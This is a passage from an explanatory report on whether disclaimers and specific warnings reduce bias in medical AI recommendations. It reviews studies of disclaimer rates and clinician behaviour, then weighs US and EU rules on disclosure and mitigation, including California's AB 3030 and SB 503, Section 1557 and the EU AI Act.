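The flags were as biased as the recommendations, so they helped only because clinicians ignored them. Clinicians did pay some attention to flags from an unbiased model (odds ratio 1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that its flags seemed unreasonable. If so, a subtler bias might have influenced the clinicians more.

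A hospital could apply this finding by having a model list the patient's risks instead of recommending a treatment. With a disclaimer, the clinician would still read the same recommendation.

### How often models give disclaimers

A warning can work only if people see it, and models now rarely describe their limitations. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

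| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, so the size of the fall depends heavily on that model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Rates also varied within the same year. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

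Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But their figures for the individual 2025 models average about 10%, so the 1.05% may have a misplaced decimal point. The average is that high mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers often. More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers with images. An accurate model can still change its answers with the patient's race and sex, as MedGemma 27B did, so accuracy may not be a good reason to leave disclaimers out.

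Counting referrals as well as disclaimers gives almost the opposite result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models from 2024 and 2025. About 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. The two studies are compatible because a model can tell someone to see a doctor without mentioning its own limitations. Reis recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so the results don't show how many answers also contained a disclaimer.

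The referrals became more explicit as the questions became more urgent. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a clear instruction to see a professional. The models adjusted this advice to the patient's situation, which a fixed notice can't do.

A referral to a health professional helps patients who use a chatbot alone. Reis cites an experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, although other research found that disclaimers had little effect. A referral is much less useful to a doctor, who is the professional the model recommends seeing. Referrals can also be biased. A model might tell a wealthy patient to go to hospital at once and a poor patient to wait and see, and Reis didn't test for this.

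Neither study counted warnings about bias. A reader can't tell from a statement such as "I am not a doctor" that the advice might have been different for another patient. The researchers also accessed the models directly, so their counts leave out any fixed notice that a chatbot's website or a hospital's software displays.

### What a specific warning can add

The best reply to the argument against disclaimers is that a warning can name the affected group, the task and the direction of the error, so clinicians know where to look.

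In the scan example, clinicians reviewed 200 of the 2,000 recommendations and reduced the gap by one point. If they had known from the notice that the model recommended too few scans for group B, they could have spent all 200 reviews on the 500 group B patients for whom the model had not recommended a scan. One in five of those patients needed a scan, so the clinicians would have found about 40 of them instead of 10, and the gap would have fallen to 6 points. They would have had to review all 500 to close the gap.

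A notice based on the triage audit might say that DeepSeek V3.1 tends to rate women with chest pain as less urgent than otherwise identical men. A nurse who read it could recheck women with chest pain and a low urgency level. She shouldn't automatically raise every woman's level, because the model gave the man and the woman the same level in most of the audit's pairs.

None of the experiments described here tested a warning like that. The closest is a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). It gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour showing how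 accurate three other language models rated the advice.

Physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it pointed to particular cases.

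The same system might not work for demographic bias. It depends on the other models disagreeing with biased advice, but models often share biases, as all nine did in the Mount Sinai study. If three models share a stereotype, they could all give a green light to the advice it produces. A better warning system for bias might run the case several times with different patient backgrounds and alert the clinician when the advice consistently changes, although it would have to allow for medically justified differences.

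Specific warnings have drawbacks too. Someone has to audit the model first, and the warning covers only the groups and tasks in the audit. It can also become outdated, because the same model can give different advice after a change of settings or supplier, as Gemma did in the pain audit. Clinicians who followed an outdated warning might correct for a bias that wasn't there.

Once a hospital knows which group a bias affects, in which task and in which direction, it has much of the information it needs to try to reduce it. A specific warning therefore makes most sense for bias that remains after mitigation, or while developers are working on a correction.

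Researchers could test specific warnings by adapting Adam and colleagues' design. They would randomly assign clinicians to a biased model with no warning, a general warning or a specific warning, or to a model whose bias developers had reduced. Clinicians would see the same cases, but the patient's group in each case would vary between clinicians. The main result would be the difference in final decisions between patient groups, because people can report feeling more cautious without treating patients more equally. The researchers would also need to measure accuracy, in case the warnings made clinicians reject good advice.

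### When a disclaimer is enough

A disclaimer is not enough in any of these situations:

- **The developer or hospital can correct the error directly.** If a model uses the old kidney equation, the hospital's software can supply the new result. A notice would instead ask every doctor to spot the mistake and redo the calculation.
- **Nobody reviews the output before it takes effect.** If software uses a model's scores to order a waiting list, a notice on the screen can't change a patient's place in it.
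- **The reader can't reach an independent judgement.** A triage nurse may have only a minute for each patient, and a patient using a chatbot at home usually lacks the medical knowledge to judge the advice.
- **The bias appears only across many patients.** The hospital then has to compare groups itself, because no clinician will see the pattern in a single case.
- **Nobody has tested the model on the group concerned.** A notice can't give the direction of an unknown error, so restricting the model's use is safer.

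A disclaimer is useful once the hospital has reduced the bias as far as it can and measured what remains. It should state who is affected and how, appear beside the recommendations it concerns, and give the clinician something practical to do. For example, a notice that oximeters can read too high on dark skin is more useful if it includes when to order a blood test.

The hospital should then check whether the gap in clinicians' final decisions has shrunk. If it hasn't, the notice may still meet a legal duty to inform people, but it isn't protecting patients from the bias.

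## What the law asks for: disclosure or mitigation

Some laws require only disclosure, which means telling patients or clinicians about the AI, while others require mitigation. A hospital that adds a notice to a biased model may therefore have done all that the law requires or almost none of it, depending on which law applies. Several of the main rules in the US and the European Union changed in 2025 and 2026.

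### California's notice to patients

California's AB 3030 is a disclosure law for health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their health. It took effect on January 1, 2025 (National Law Review, 2024), and the state's lawmakers still described it as existing law in September 2026.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires each message produced by generative AI to include a disclaimer saying so and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, and at the start and end of an audio message. In an online chat or a video, it must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and bills don't need a disclaimer. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) shows that legislators narrowed the bill to clinical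 information while it was under debate.

A message also needs no notice if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Since bias rarely shows in a single message, a biased message could pass review and reach the patient without notice.

Patients learn from the disclaimer where a message came from, but not whether the advice is reliable or fair. A clinic could comply fully even if its model gave homeless patients worse advice than other patients.

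### The federal duty to reduce discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. That money includes Medicare and Medicaid payments, as Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains, so the ban covers most US hospitals. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which are any tools, software or not, that support clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives triage flowcharts as a non-software example.

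The rule is 45 CFR 92.210, and its text is in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). It creates three duties:

- **Don't discriminate.** A hospital must not use a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- **Identify risky tools.** It must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
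- **Mitigate the risk.** For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

The duties to identify and mitigate have applied since May 1, 2025. The regulation doesn't define "reasonable". HHS decides case by case, considering the hospital's resources and the tool's complexity (Rochman, 2024, *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*). If HHS finds discrimination, it can order the hospital to remedy the effects.

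The duty to mitigate depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. This test works well for a calculator with a box for race, like the old kidney equation, but less well for a language model. Patient notes usually give age and sex, so a model that reads them is probably covered, although a hospital could argue that free text isn't an "input variable". A program that predicted healthcare costs from insurance and past appointments alone could disadvantage Black patients without triggering the duties to identify and mitigate, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

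Income and housing aren't on the rule's list of characteristics. A model that treats homeless patients worse may therefore fall outside the rule, unless the difference also amounts to discrimination by race, disability or another listed characteristic.

### What has changed in enforcement

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. HHS listed the affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). The rule on decision support tools isn't among them, and HHS confirmed that the rest of the regulation remains in force. But HHS can't use the regulation against a hospital whose model treats patients differently because of their gender identity.

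A second change concerns disparate impact, where a practice has worse effects on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. The change matters for language models because their bias is usually unintended. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

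The change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) points out. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination and part of its enforcement procedure from Title VI, so it is unclear whether HHS or a court would still treat an unintended racial gap as discrimination under Section 1557. If they wouldn't, the duty to reduce "the risk of discrimination" might also narrow, although its wording hasn't changed.

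Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online compliance guidance had made HHS's future enforcement less clear.

### Information from the developer

A hospital can't easily assess a tool if it knows little about how the developer built and tested it. A federal rule from December 2023 requires some disclosure for tools that come with certified health IT, meaning record software that has passed a federal certification programme. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must provide detailed information about predictive tools, including AI. This information is often called a model card, and according to Healthcare Dive it covers the tool's value, how to use it, its known risks and how the developer maintains it.

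A model card can help more than AB 3030's disclaimer because it can describe a specific weakness to someone who can act on it. But the model card requirement doesn't cover a general chatbot that a doctor opens in a web browser.

In December 2025, HHS proposed a wider deregulation of health IT, with comments due by February 27, 2026. The proposal would remove the model card requirement completely, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a page from ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme. ONC argued that model cards had no demonstrated clinical utility and that removing them fitted the White House's policy on AI, Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. ONC still listed the rule as proposed in August 2026, and the requirement stands until a final rule takes effect.

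The criticism about clinical utility is reasonable, since a document that nobody reads won't help patients. But a hospital could use a model card to decide which groups to include in its own audit. Without the cards, hospitals would have less information to help them meet the same duties under Section 1557.

### California's new duty to act

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 503, which adds a duty to mitigate. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

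The signed text of SB 503, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), covers AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Developers and healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", such as worse care because of a protected characteristic. Developers must then make reasonable efforts to reduce that risk. Hospitals and clinics must monitor the systems regularly and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce it too.

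SB 503 applies based on a system's foreseeable effects rather than its inputs, so removing race from the prompt wouldn't exempt a model. Its list of protected characteristics, which differs from the federal one, includes sexual orientation, primary language and immigration status, but not age, income or housing.

Developers must also give hospitals documents that describe the training data, the testing for bias and any known risks. Reed Smith's lawyers expect hospitals to welcome this requirement because developers are generally unwilling to provide such information. SB 503 contains no specific penalty, and complying with it is no defence against a discrimination claim.

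### The European Union's rules on data

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients. Under Article 10, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must train and test them on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also check this data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

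Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. This could expose a mistake like using healthcare costs as a measure of need.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

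| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed uses | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Emergency triage is a listed use, but triage software can also be a medical device, so developers may disagree about which date applies.

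The Omnibus amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Measuring a racial gap requires data on patients' race, which EU privacy law restricts. The amendment extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

### A hospital that adds only a notice

Suppose a California hospital that accepts Medicare uses a triage model supplied with its certified health record software. In December 2026, the hospital's own audit shows that the model rates women with chest pain as less urgent than otherwise identical men, by more than chance can explain. The hospital leaves the model unchanged and adds the notice "AI-generated. May be inaccurate or biased." to the nurses' screen.

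| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the notice meet the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 3030 | In force | The duty doesn't arise, because the output goes to nurses rather than patients |
| Section 1557: identify risky tools | In force | No, but the audit helps to meet it |
| Section 1557: mitigate the risk | In force | Uncertain, but probably not |
| Section 1557: don't discriminate | In force, with its scope in doubt | No, if the gap counts as discrimination |
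| Model cards | In force, with a proposal to withdraw them | No, because this duty falls on the developer |
| SB 503 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, if the hospital were in the EU | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because the provider must address bias in the data |

The notice doesn't clearly satisfy any of these duties. If patients chatted with the model directly, AB 3030 would apply, but the notice still wouldn't comply because it has no instructions for reaching a human.

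The hardest question is whether a notice can count as a reasonable effort to mitigate. The federal rule concerns discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", so a hospital could argue that a warning reduces the risk by changing what nurses do. That argument is weak for a general notice, because such warnings worked unreliably in experiments. It would be stronger if the hospital used the notice to tell nurses to recheck women with chest pain, and could show that the gap in the nurses' final decisions had shrunk.

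The hospital's resources matter too. A small clinic that can't alter the model might reasonably do less than a large hospital with its own engineers. But even the clinic could stop using the model for chest pain, so it would struggle to argue that it could do nothing more than provide a notice.

It is also uncertain whether the gap itself is illegal. The July 2026 change to Title VI doesn't cover sex, so it doesn't directly affect this case. If the gap were between Black and White patients, the hospital could argue that nobody intended it. But the audit and the notice would both show that the hospital knew about the problem, and investigators looking for intent could consider that knowledge alongside the gap.

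Once the high-risk rules in the EU AI Act apply, Article 26 would require the hospital to monitor the system. If the hospital had reason to think the system put patients' health or rights at risk, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A hospital that turned a general chatbot into a triage tool could itself become the provider and take on all the provider's duties on data and bias.

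### How strict should the duty be?

One reason for flexible legal duties is that remedies for bias are unpredictable. A debiasing prompt that helps one model can make another worse, so a law that required a particular prompt or training method would force some hospitals to make their models worse. A law that required equal results could encourage hospitals to worsen results for the better-served groups or remove warranted differences between groups.

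Cost is another objection. The California Hospital Association, which represents nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, supported SB 503's duty to make reasonable efforts but opposed an amendment that would have required developers to have their systems independently audited every year from 2030, partly because audits are very expensive. The final law doesn't include the audits.

HHS also objects that rules based on effects push hospitals to make decisions by race to improve their statistics. Some remedies for bias do use race. CAse Prompting matches patients with past cases partly by race, and a hospital could set a different alarm threshold for each group. HHS might regard either as intentional discrimination. Section 1557 allows hospitals to take voluntary steps to help underserved groups, but only if those steps are nondiscriminatory. Giving a group's cases more weight in training and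 then applying the same rule to every patient seems safer, although this too is untested.

The case for strict duties is that "reasonable efforts" may mean very little if nobody checks them. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the National Health Law Program welcomed the federal rule but argued that the rule's effect depends on what counts as reasonable and on strong enforcement. Complaints are unlikely to expose this kind of bias, because patients see only their own results. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed the independent audits in SB 503 to make developers more accountable.

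The objections to strict rules are much weaker against a strict duty to measure than against a rule that dictates the remedy or the result. A basic test on short cases can be cheap, as the pain audit showed, and it doesn't commit a hospital to any particular correction. A law could require hospitals to measure the gaps in their final decisions and report them to a regulator, but let them choose the remedy. SB 503 requires regular monitoring, but hospitals don't have to show the results to anyone.
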